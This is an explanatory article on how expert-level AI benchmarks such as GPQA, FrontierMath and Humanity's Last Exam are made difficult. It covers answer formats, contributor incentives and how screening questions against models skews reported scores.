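# How expert-level AI benchmarks are made hard, and how to read the scores models get on them

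## What an expert-level benchmark is and what its difficulty means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare models. Each item has a reference answer, and together these form the answer key. Researchers mark a model's answers against the key and report the percentage that match, which is called the model's accuracy or score.

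An expert-level benchmark consists of questions at the edge of specialist knowledge, which a researcher in the right field can work out but one in a neighboring field may not understand. Its makers choose and check the questions so that the best AI models do badly when the benchmark is released. The accuracy of those models at that time is the release score. A low release score may mean that models lack the knowledge or skill the questions require. It may also result from how people selected the questions, wrote the answer key or ran the test, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

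### How an answer becomes a score

Multiple choice is the easiest case. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online material, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. To mark a model, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it each question followed by the word "Answer" and counted the letter from A to D to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer.

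Somebody who guesses gets a quarter of such questions right, so MMLU's chance level (the score that guessing alone would earn) is 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26%, no better than guessing. The largest scored 43.9%. If one pretends that a model either knows an answer outright or guesses blindly, then a score s goes with a known share k through

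s = k + (1 − k)/4,

and 43.9% works out at a k of about 25%. Real models are messier than that, since a model may rule out one option and still waver between the other three. Still, the sum gives an idea of how much of a respectable-looking score can come from guessing.

Questions without answer choices are harder to guess correctly but also harder to grade. An answer of 0.5 should count as correct when the key has 1/2, so simply comparing the text isn't enough. Benchmark makers either have a second AI model judge whether the two answers are equivalent or require answers in a form that a program can check.

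Models also answer with some randomness, so the same model may get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A model's solve probability on an item is its chance of answering that item correctly on one attempt, and its expected score is the average of its solve probabilities over all the items. A single-attempt score of 30% could therefore come from a model that always solves the same 30% of items and never the rest, or from one that has a 30% chance of solving each item.

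A benchmark's ceiling is the score a perfect answerer would get, and it falls below 100% when the answer key has errors. If the key is wrong for one item in ten, a perfect answerer scores 90%, and a model that scores 45% has solved half of the items with correct keys (unless some of its points came from repeating the key's mistakes). A benchmark has reached saturation when the top models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer separate them.

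### Why MMLU stopped being enough

MMLU looked hard in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test-takers where exam statistics existed and an educated guess where they did not. The largest GPT-3 model scored less than half that, and they thought the test would likely remain a goal for a long time. By early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models had passed 90%.

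If a model scores 90% on a benchmark, its successor can score at most ten points higher, however much better it is, and errors in the answer key reduce that room further. Phan and colleagues gave this as their reason for building a harder test. Their benchmark is one of three that come up often in discussions of expert-level testing.

The oldest of them is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and seven co-authors published in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option questions meant to be too hard for a clever non-expert with a search engine. The main set has 448 questions (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026), and an extended set has 546 (*USA*, 2026). Most published scores now refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. A sample question on the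 documentation page *GPQA* lists four energy differences and asks which would let a physicist tell two energy levels apart. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, where random guessing would score 25%. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, a gap of about two questions.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced it in *FrontierMath* (November 2024) and said that a typical problem takes an expert hours or days. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to some of the problems. There are now 338 problems, made up of a base set of 295 and 43 exceptionally difficult ones that Epoch calls Tier 4. Epoch keeps all but twelve unpublished so that developers cannot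 train models on them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a problem-writer's account, presents the benchmark as a response to an AI system's silver medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and says that one question "does not so much as parse" for mathematicians outside number theory. The same account gives the rule that made a benchmark of this size possible. However abstract the problem, its answer must be one exact number of about twenty digits, so nobody needs to read a proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a slightly looser format, in which the model submits a short computer program whose output, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, earns one point or none. Guessing is hopeless, yet the best models at launch scored about 2%.

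Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was released in January 2025 and published in the journal *Nature* a year later. Its organisers were the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. The public set has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* paper of 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium give several examples. One asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the flat tendon of the muscle that lowers the tail. Another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone.

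About three quarters of HLE's items require a short exact answer of this kind, and the remaining 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options. Around 14% of all items include an image. For the release scores, OpenAI's o3-mini model judged whether each answer matched the key. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* describes a similar procedure, with one attempt per question and a small tolerance for numerical answers.

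Someone guessing on HLE would get at most a fifth of the multiple-choice items right, which is 4.8% of the whole benchmark, plus an occasional correct numerical answer by luck on items like the hummingbird question. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% when HLE was released, which may be less than a guesser would have got. A capable model could score this low because HLE kept only questions that chosen models had failed.

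### Hard for whom?

The probability that a question is answered correctly depends on both the question and who is answering it, and so does its difficulty. The same wording can be hard for one answerer and easy for another. Specialists in the relevant field answered 65% of GPQA's questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with web access and over half an hour spent on each question. GPT-4 scored close to the non-specialists, while today's leading models score far above the specialists on GPQA's Diamond questions.

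Hendrycks and colleagues gave MMLU to non-specialists recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These people scored 34.5%, nine points below the largest GPT-3 model. The test was therefore harder for ordinary adults than for the model, and much easier for specialists than for either.

The order of difficulty among subjects was also different for GPT-3 than it would be for a person. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with the answer 3, a mistake we would not expect from a schoolchild who can recite the rule.

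A question can also be hard for people but easy for a model. Most people, and probably most biologists, would fail the hummingbird question, but a model whose training data included the right anatomical paper might just recall the number. HLE's rules for contributors allow questions about very specific facts, including trivia and local customs, as well as questions that need graduate-level expertise. Nearly every human reader may fail both a question about an obscure fact and one that needs a long derivation, while a model may be much more likely to get one right than the other.

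"The answerer" also has to include the model's settings. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at several effort levels, which set roughly how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. Its HLE score differs by eight points between the "high" and "max" levels, so a claim about how hard HLE is for Claude Fable 5.2 has to specify the effort level.

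A table with a row for each model and a column for each item shows how an item's difficulty depends on the models tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* has such a table for 19 models and 1,792 HLE items. Each cell is marked right, wrong or not tested, and 39% of the cells have a result. The share of right answers in a row is that model's score on the items it attempted, and the share in a column measures how easy that item is for these 19 models only. Adding a stronger model can raise the share in a column without any change to the item.

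Some items may go unsolved because their answer keys are wrong. A model that solves such an item gets no credit, so scores alone can't distinguish the item from one that is too hard for current models. Errors occur even when mathematicians write and vet the items. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing twelve. Some of those errors may have been in the wording rather than the answer, but either kind can cause a good solver to be marked wrong.

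### Two things called calibration

Difficulty calibration means setting and measuring how hard a benchmark is for models and for people. In a table of results, "calibration" usually means confidence calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For HLE, Phan and colleagues asked each model to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. If a model is well calibrated, half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence should be right.

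Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) summarises the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy as a root mean square calibration error. Researchers usually compute this by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and taking the square root of the average squared gap, weighted by group size. An error of zero means perfect calibration. GPT-4o got 2.7% of HLE's questions right and had a calibration error of 89 percentage points, so it was nearly always sure of its wrong answers. Calibration error doesn't measure how hard the benchmark is, because a model that got the same 2.7% right but stated 2.7% confidence every time would have an error close to zero.

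Accuracy and calibration error are reported together, and both can change. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in 2026, reported that GPT-5, a later model, had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. That calibration error is a large improvement but still poor. Only accuracy indicates how difficult the questions are.

That number kept rising. In early 2025, the best model in Phan and colleagues' release table was o3-mini at its high setting, which scored 13.4% on the questions that need no image. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.3% at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis's results.

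## Choosing what should make the questions hard

When the benchmarks came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 2.7% of HLE and no more than 2% of FrontierMath. Similar scores can come from quite different kinds of failure, and the people who design the questions decide which kind will be common. A model may miss an HLE question because it never came across a detail of hummingbird anatomy, and miss a FrontierMath problem because of one slip in a calculation that would take a mathematician all day.

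Designers can make a question hard by requiring rare knowledge, long chains of reasoning or heavy computation, by posing an unfamiliar problem, or by making the answer difficult to find by web search. Most hard questions combine several of these, so when a model answers one wrong, it is hard to tell from that answer alone which one caused the error.

### Sources of difficulty

Questions that test rare knowledge probably take the least effort to write. One HLE question gives the Hebrew text of a verse from Psalm 104 and asks for its closed syllables (those that end in a consonant sound), according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. A model that hasn't learned that research will probably fail, however well it reasons. A low score on questions like this is mainly evidence of gaps in the model's knowledge, which its developers could fill with more training text or a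 search tool without improving its reasoning.

A model that is good at each step of a solution can still fail questions that take many steps. Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the model solves the question with probability pⁿ. A model that is 95% reliable per step would solve a 20-step question 36% of the time and a 50-step question 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it would solve the 50-step question 61% of the time. The formula is only rough because models catch some of their own mistakes, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can greatly raise a low score.

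An unfamiliar problem requires an idea that the solver can't recall. Failing such a problem comes closest to what people usually mean by a limit on reasoning, but it's hard to be sure that a problem is unfamiliar to a model trained on most of the literature. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* discusses a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad in which two players lay out cities and roads on a plane. The winning strategy produces a network that mathematicians call a Gabriel graph. Contestants probably had to come up with the idea themselves, whereas xAI's Grok 4 Heavy could recall it and used it to get further than earlier models, though its proof contained a mistake.

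Heavy computation adds the most difficulty when the model has no tools. In another problem that Epoch AI discusses, from a high-school contest called the AIME, the solver must count the ordered triples (a, b, c) of positive integers up to 3⁶ for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. There are about 387 million triples. A short program can group the cubes by remainder and count the right combinations almost at once, but no model had solved the problem without running code at the time. A model that gets such a problem wrong may have failed mainly because it couldn't run code.

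Unlike other sources of difficulty, resistance to web search removes a shortcut without making the question harder to reason about. If a quick search would find the answer, a low score may only mean that the model was offline. Designers can prevent this without banning search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test that let models use the web because the problems are unpublished and a mathematician would look up papers too.

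### What HLE's organisers asked for

Phan and colleagues wanted questions that were original, unambiguous and closed-ended, with a single answer that specialists would accept. Contributors could draw on unpublished research or combine published findings in a non-trivial way, and they had to send a detailed solution with each question. Under the instructions to reviewers, a question that began "Give a proof of" or "Explain why" usually scored zero, because the organisers couldn't mark the answers properly. Moral questions also scored zero. A question about law needed a date, such as "as of 2024", because the correct answer might change.

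"Not searchable" meant only that a simple web search shouldn't turn up the answer, which could still be in a book or a journal article. After release, the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it, checked them by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find. Leading models' scores stayed about the same. This may be because few questions were removed, or because those questions were about as hard as the rest for models without search.

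The rules were looser about expertise. Besides trivia, reviewers could accept chess strategy and a handful of riddles or questions about films, if they were difficult. They could also accept a question below graduate level if the models got it wrong. Such a question qualified as hard because the models failed it, so a wrong answer on HLE isn't always a failure at expert work.

Phan and colleagues recognised that models could fail a question even if it didn't test advanced knowledge. In a second round of review, reviewers scored questions from 0 to 6, with 5 meaning good enough to include. They were to give a 3 to any question that was "artificially difficult", such as one that required a calculator for a large calculation or required running code. The models had no access to these tools during the test, so such a question would have been hard only because they lacked them.

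The same calculation could be reasonable in FrontierMath, where Epoch AI lets models write and run Python programs. The model still has to work out what to compute, but the computer does the arithmetic. Whether a difficulty is artificial therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the question.

### FrontierMath's tiers and ratings

FrontierMath has four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* compares the lower tiers to the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, and the level just above it. A professional mathematician might work on a Tier 4 problem personally or hand it to a collaborator, a postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student.

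Sources don't always use these labels the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides FrontierMath into about 25% olympiad-level problems, 50% graduate-level and 25% research-level. These seem to be the original three tiers, so its "research-level" problems would be the ones Epoch now considers suitable for an advanced graduate student. A claim that a model can solve research-level FrontierMath problems could therefore refer to either Tier 3 or Tier 4.

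The authors also gave each problem three more detailed ratings: background, creativity and execution. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes the definitions from Elliot Glazer, the Epoch mathematician who helped create the benchmark. Background is how much mathematics a solver needs to know, from advanced high-school level to specialist research. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas. Execution is the number of hours it would then take to compute the answer.

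Background corresponds roughly to rare knowledge, creativity to unfamiliarity, and execution to long chains and computation. Separating them is useful because the total time a problem takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A problem that takes a mathematician two hours of ideas and ten of calculation takes as long as one that needs ten hours of ideas and two of calculation, but a model that can run code may get through most of the first one in minutes.

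Glazer also reported that, of the problems models had solved around the end of 2024, about 40% were from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. If the tiers made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the benchmark, then a Tier 1 problem was four times as likely to have been solved as a Tier 3 problem. The tiers roughly tracked difficulty for models. But Glazer thought that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". Second Thoughts suggests that a solver that knows an enormous number of tricks, and has many attempts at finding one that works, may find some problems easier than their authors intended.

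### CritPt, a research-level example from physics

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a physics benchmark that combines several of these difficulties and lets us separate some of them. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges from their own research, at the level of a warm-up exercise that a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. A challenge might involve changing the conditions of a published result, applying a known method to a new system or working out a step that a paper had left out. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average.

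The one published challenge is about a quantum code that stores two qubits of information in four physical ones so that errors can be detected. The solver gets a circuit in which every two-qubit gate fails with probability p, and must work out how close the final state is to the intended one after discarding the runs in which an error was detected. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p. If the solver overlooks one way errors can combine, a coefficient will be wrong and so will the answer.

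Zhu and colleagues ran each model five times on the other 70 challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, averaged 5.7% without tools (20 correct answers in 350 attempts), 10.6% when it could run code (37 correct) and 12.6% when it could also search the web (44 correct). No other model scored above 2%. Running code nearly doubled GPT-5's score, so computation was part of the difficulty. Search added only seven correct answers. Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that their questions can't easily be answered by looking things up, though it could also mean that GPT-5 wasn't very good at searching.

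They also broke the challenges into 190 smaller questions, called checkpoints, which the models answered in order. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 15.3% on these when it had to build on its own earlier answers and 20.0% when it was given the correct ones. Carrying its own errors forward therefore lowered its score by about five points. Even with the correct earlier answers, it got four fifths of the checkpoints wrong, so the length of the full challenge can't have been the main obstacle. However, the checkpoints often involve several steps themselves, and the last one in the published example is the full challenge question.

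### How the answer format limits the questions

Designers also have to choose an answer format. The format affects how often a model can score by luck, how easy the answers are to mark, and which questions designers can ask.

| Format | Examples | Chance of a lucky guess | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, a quarter of HLE | 25% with four options, 20% or less with five or more | Compare a letter with the key |
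| Short exact answer | Most of HLE | Negligible for a long list, perhaps 10% or more for a small whole number | Ask another model whether the answers match |
| Computed object | FrontierMath, CritPt | Under 1% by design in FrontierMath | Run a program that compares the answers |

When a model reached the right answer to an HLE question through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to change the question so that lucky guesses were less likely, for instance by adding answer choices.

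Physics questions need extra care because their answers are often easily guessed values such as 0, 1/2 or π. Zhu and colleagues asked for quantities that depend on the details of the specific system, usually long decimals, large integers or complicated formulas. Where they couldn't avoid a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if the model got them all right. With five such questions, the chance of getting credit by random guessing falls from 50% to about 3%.

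Marking these answers takes more preparation than comparing multiple-choice letters. CritPt's grading program accepts numbers within a tolerance set by the physicists and uses algebra software to check whether two formulas are equivalent. If a formula is too complicated for that, the model submits a Python function, which the program runs on test cases. The program took a lot of work to set up, but it can now mark answers from any number of models.

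Besiroglu and colleagues call FrontierMath's problems "guessproof", meaning a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. This doesn't rule out informed guesses. Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. In one case the model spotted a pattern and got the right answer by assuming that it held in general, without trying to prove it. The reviewers found shortcuts of this kind, which Epoch calls "cheesing", in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, but in most the model had solved the problem as intended.

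FrontierMath's creators knew of a similar case at launch. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes them on a problem where a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer accurately. They argued that this tactic failed on the overwhelming majority of problems, because the models' overall accuracy was low. This inference was fair when models scored 2%, but it gets weaker as scores rise.

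A more basic objection to asking for a single checkable answer is that experts rarely work that way. Mathematicians mostly want proofs. For FrontierMath, they have to write questions whose answer is a number or something similar, and such questions tend to reward knowing the right theorem and calculating accurately. It's harder to write one that nobody can solve without a new idea. The benchmark may therefore be an unrepresentative sample of mathematics that favors models trained on a lot of the literature and able to run code.

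A public Tier 4 sample in *Calabi-Yau at 50* shows how an author can adapt a problem to fit the format. The solver must use difficult number theory to find a certain polynomial, then evaluate it at two primes, add the results, raise the sum to a power and divide by another quantity from the problem. The answer is an integer of about seventy digits. The last few operations seem intended mainly to produce a number that nobody could guess.

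Results from 2025 give the objection some support. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's Deep Think set a record of 29% on FrontierMath's first three tiers. But Epoch AI didn't see it solve the problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad that needed more creativity or more intricate proofs. Epoch AI also reports that Grok 4 scored 88% on short-answer school competitions but at most 21% on the olympiad, which requires proofs. The olympiad problems were also harder, so the format can't explain the whole gap. The weakness at proofs didn't last long, as unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI scored the equivalent of 83% on the same olympiad.

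*ATLAS* (2025), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly argues that converting problems into multiple-choice questions or simple expressions, so that answers are easy to check, has disconnected science benchmarks from real scientific questions. More than half of the roughly 800 problems in its benchmark have several parts, and an answer may be an equation, a list of chemical products or even a short proof. A panel of AI models marks the answers. Zhu and colleagues chose not to rely on such judges because superficial wording can distort their marks and they may not be able to assess work beyond their own ability.

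The main argument for a single checkable answer is that, with no proofs to read, a test can be large and consistent. *Calabi-Yau at 50* contrasts FrontierMath's hundreds of problems with First Proof, a project that collects proofs and works in batches of ten. Human graders may also disagree about partial credit, and companies that grade their own models' proofs may use different standards. A program that compares two integers has none of these problems. (Models can also write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, as Epoch AI now requires for a set of unsolved problems.)

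These advantages make the format useful for comparing models. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have proved the result, or that it would do as well on mathematics without numerical answers.

### What contributors get for their questions

Rewards influence which questions people write. HLE paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and the organisers ordered the names by number of accepted questions.

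At most 550 questions could win money, and the public set alone has 2,500, so most accepted questions earned only co-authorship. One accepted question was enough to make someone a co-author, and further ones moved them up the author list. A question about an obscure fact that models happen to get wrong would count as much towards this as a problem that took weeks to devise, and is much quicker to write. The large prizes gave contributors a reason to write better questions, since the organisers picked the winners for quality.

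Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, a job advertisement for what appears to be FrontierMath, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. The hardest questions paid a little over three times as much as the easiest, so if they took more than about three times as long to write, a writer would earn more per hour from easy ones.

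For Tier 4, Epoch AI instead invited mathematicians to a two-day meeting and asked each to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. This is a good way to get specialist problems, and it also means that rare knowledge is probably part of what makes them hard. The earlier advertisement required applicants to have PhD-level mathematics and experience of hard problems that require programming, such as those on the website Project Euler. People with that experience may well favour problems that end in a computation.

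## Screening the questions against current models

Contributors to HLE could submit a question only after current models had failed it. This is model screening, also called adversarial filtering, in which benchmark makers test each question on chosen models (the screening models) and keep only the questions those models get wrong. Screening lowers release scores by an amount that depends on the rule for keeping a question and the choice of screening models.

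### HLE's pipeline

Phan and colleagues screened questions by testing them on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions without an image were also tested on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer matched the contributor's. An exact-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right.

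The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. If six models each guess at random on a five-option question, all six will be wrong only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A rule requiring every model to fail would therefore reject about three quarters of the questions the models can't answer, while allowing one right answer keeps 66% of them. Phan and colleagues also describe the rule as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. For a five-option question and six models, the two versions give the same result, because one right answer in six is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. They give different results for image questions, which only four models screened, because one right answer in four is 25%, above the 20% threshold.

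The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Contributors could change a question and try it again, so the ratio of these two numbers isn't quite a pass rate for questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. The organisers and the most thorough reviewers then picked the final benchmark questions in a second round. The public set has 2,500 questions, about one for every 28 attempts, and the organisers also hold back a private set.

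Reviewers also had to check that the models had really failed, since the automatic comparison sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong. Other parts of the review may have made the published questions easier for the same models than the versions they had failed. According to the instructions, models often get a question right once someone improves its mathematical formatting or converts an image into text.

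When Phan and colleagues ran the finished benchmark, the screening models still got a few questions right. The researchers attributed this to randomness in the models' answers and left those questions in rather than filter more strongly.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had people write questions to fool a model before expert-level benchmarks existed. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), from the University of North Carolina and Facebook AI Research, used this method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote examples to fool a model, then the researchers trained a new model and people wrote examples to fool that one. There were three rounds, each harder than the last. The researchers wanted a benchmark that would last longer and be harder to pass with superficial tricks.

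Other researchers started from a finished dataset and removed the questions that were easy for a model. HLE combines the two methods. Its contributors could rewrite a question after seeing the models solve it, and the organisers accepted only questions that had passed this screening. The main change since 2019 is who writes the questions and what they know.

### What screening does to a model's score

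Take one model and a question that it solves with probability p. The question survives screening with probability 1 − p. If the model's second attempt is independent of its first, the chance that the question survives and the model then solves it is p(1 − p). Averaging both quantities over all the candidate questions (written E) and dividing gives the model's expected score on the questions that survive:

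expected score = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

Suppose the model has a solve probability of 0.9 on 40% of the candidate questions, 0.5 on another 30% and 0.05 on the remaining 30%. Before screening, it would score 52.5%.

| Solve probability | Share of candidates | Points towards score before | Share of surviving questions | Points towards score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 36.0 | 8% | 7.6 |
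| 0.5 | 30% | 15.0 | 32% | 15.8 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 1.5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Total | 100% | 52.5 | 100% | 26.4 |

The score halves, although the model has not changed, because screening has removed most of the questions the model could answer. Screening has also kept a few questions that the model nearly always gets right but happened to miss once, and those contribute over a quarter of the new score.

The formula can be rearranged to show what the drop depends on. If m is the model's average solve probability and V is the variance of its solve probabilities across questions, then

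expected score = m − V/(1 − m)

If a model has the same 30% chance of solving every question, removing the ones it solves leaves its expected score at 30%, whereas a model that always solves the same 30% of questions and never the rest falls to zero. Real models are somewhere between the two, and the more consistent they are in which questions they solve, the more screening lowers their scores.

HLE accepted a text-only question with an exact answer only if six models all got it wrong. If all six had the solve probabilities in the table and erred independently on each question, a question with solve probability p would pass with probability (1 − p)⁶, and each model would score about 6% when rerun on the questions that passed. Four of the six appear in HLE's results table, where they scored between 2% and 8% on text-only questions. I invented the probabilities, so they are not evidence about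 the questions HLE rejected, but the arithmetic shows that models able to answer half of what contributors submit could still score this low.

### Rules that tolerate some right answers

Newer benchmarks often keep questions that the screening models sometimes solve. For *ATLAS*, several strong reasoning models attempted each problem ten times, and the problem stayed if they solved it at most 40% of the time. Otherwise it went back to its author, who could drop it or make it harder and resubmit. The stated goal was for the best models to score under 20% on the benchmark.

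Ten attempts measure solve probability much better than one, so ATLAS's rule can filter out easy questions more effectively than HLE's, even though it allows a 40% success rate and HLE requires every model to fail. If ATLAS's rule is applied to the single model in the table above, a question with a solve probability of 0.9 has about one chance in 7,000 of surviving, compared with one in ten when the model gets one attempt and must fail it. The model's expected score on the surviving questions is 17%, compared with 26% under the single-attempt rule.

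*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used a similar cap for open-ended business problems. Forty-seven experienced professionals wrote 413 tasks set in European companies, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task, and a Google model marked its answer against the checklist. A task qualified if Haiku's answers satisfied an average of no more than 60% of the checklist over five runs. The professionals needed about 30 attempts per task on average to meet this limit.

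With this many retries, an author who keeps making small changes will eventually get a low score partly by luck. Authors could also rewrite the checklist, so some may have passed by asking for more detail in the answer rather than posing a harder problem. Of the 413 tasks, 176 have a Haiku score between 50% and 60%. That is the narrowest of the three difficulty bands Arnal and colleagues report, but it contains the most tasks, as one would expect if many authors stopped as soon as they were under the cap.

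*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks by their difficulty relative to a larger pool, with no fixed cap on model scores. Experts wrote a pool of 599 tasks, grouped into simulated companies with their own ledgers, invoices and spreadsheets. Leading models did so well on the pool that it left little room to separate them. Benchek and colleagues therefore took each company with at least 16 approved tasks and averaged three screening models' scores on its 16 hardest. The ten companies with the lowest averages made up the final benchmark of 160 tasks. Because whole companies were kept or dropped, a lucky or unlucky run on one task mattered less than it would under HLE's rule.

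In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) report enough about their screening to check its effect on real models. Their questions have four options and ask which photographs and drawings show the same building. They generated 2,200 questions, kept the 1,013 that at most two of four screening models answered correctly, and cut these to 354 by hand. Of the final questions, 33 were solved by none of the screening models, 77 by one and 244 by two, so the four models gave a total of 565 right answers to these questions during screening.

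On the finished benchmark, three of the same four models gave 645 right answers, more than all four combined had given earlier on the same questions. Changes in the prompt or the image settings could explain some of the difference, but the formula predicts a rise when questions are kept partly because models happened to miss them.

### Models that didn't take part

Now suppose that a second model is just as good as the screening model on the original pool, with the same average solve probability and the same variance, but finds different questions easy. Its expected score on the surviving questions is

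m − C/(1 − m)

where C is the covariance between the two models' solve probabilities, a measure of how far they find the same questions easy. C can't be larger than V, so the second model scores at least as high as the screening model. They come out equal only if they have the same solve probability on every question.

In the example, the screening model falls from 52.5% to 26%. An equally good model whose strengths are unrelated to the screening model's would stay at 52.5%. If their strengths had a correlation of 0.6, it would score about 37%. Anyone who saw only the final scores would think the second model was considerably better than the screening model. The same effect can make a model released after the benchmark look like a larger advance than it is.

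Most benchmarks screen questions with several models, so one model's failure doesn't by itself decide whether a question is kept. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that being one of the screening models can't raise a model's score, compared with giving its place to an outside model, provided that the answers used for screening are also the ones scored. This is because a model's vote matters only for questions where the other models' results are right at the threshold, and each of those questions is kept if the model fails it and removed if the model solves it.

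The model can recover some of the loss if researchers collect fresh answers, as they usually do. Li found that the penalty persisted on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, even when the models answered in a different prompt format. Choosing half of the screening models from one line also put that line's other models at a small disadvantage.

### Looking for the effect in HLE's results

HLE's release table has four screening models and four others. On text-only questions, which all eight could attempt, the results were:

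| Model | Used for screening? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

The models used for screening average 4.8% and the others 7.9%, as would be expected if screening lowers the scores of the models used for it. The two highest scores belong to models that weren't used for screening, but so does the second-lowest, from xAI's Grok 2.

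The best comparison is probably between o1 and the two models above it, since all three reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's lead over o1 is 0.7 points, or about 15 of some 2,150 questions, which could easily be chance. o3-mini's lead is too large to be explained by chance, but o3-mini may be a better model for these questions, and Phan and colleagues ran it at its high reasoning setting.

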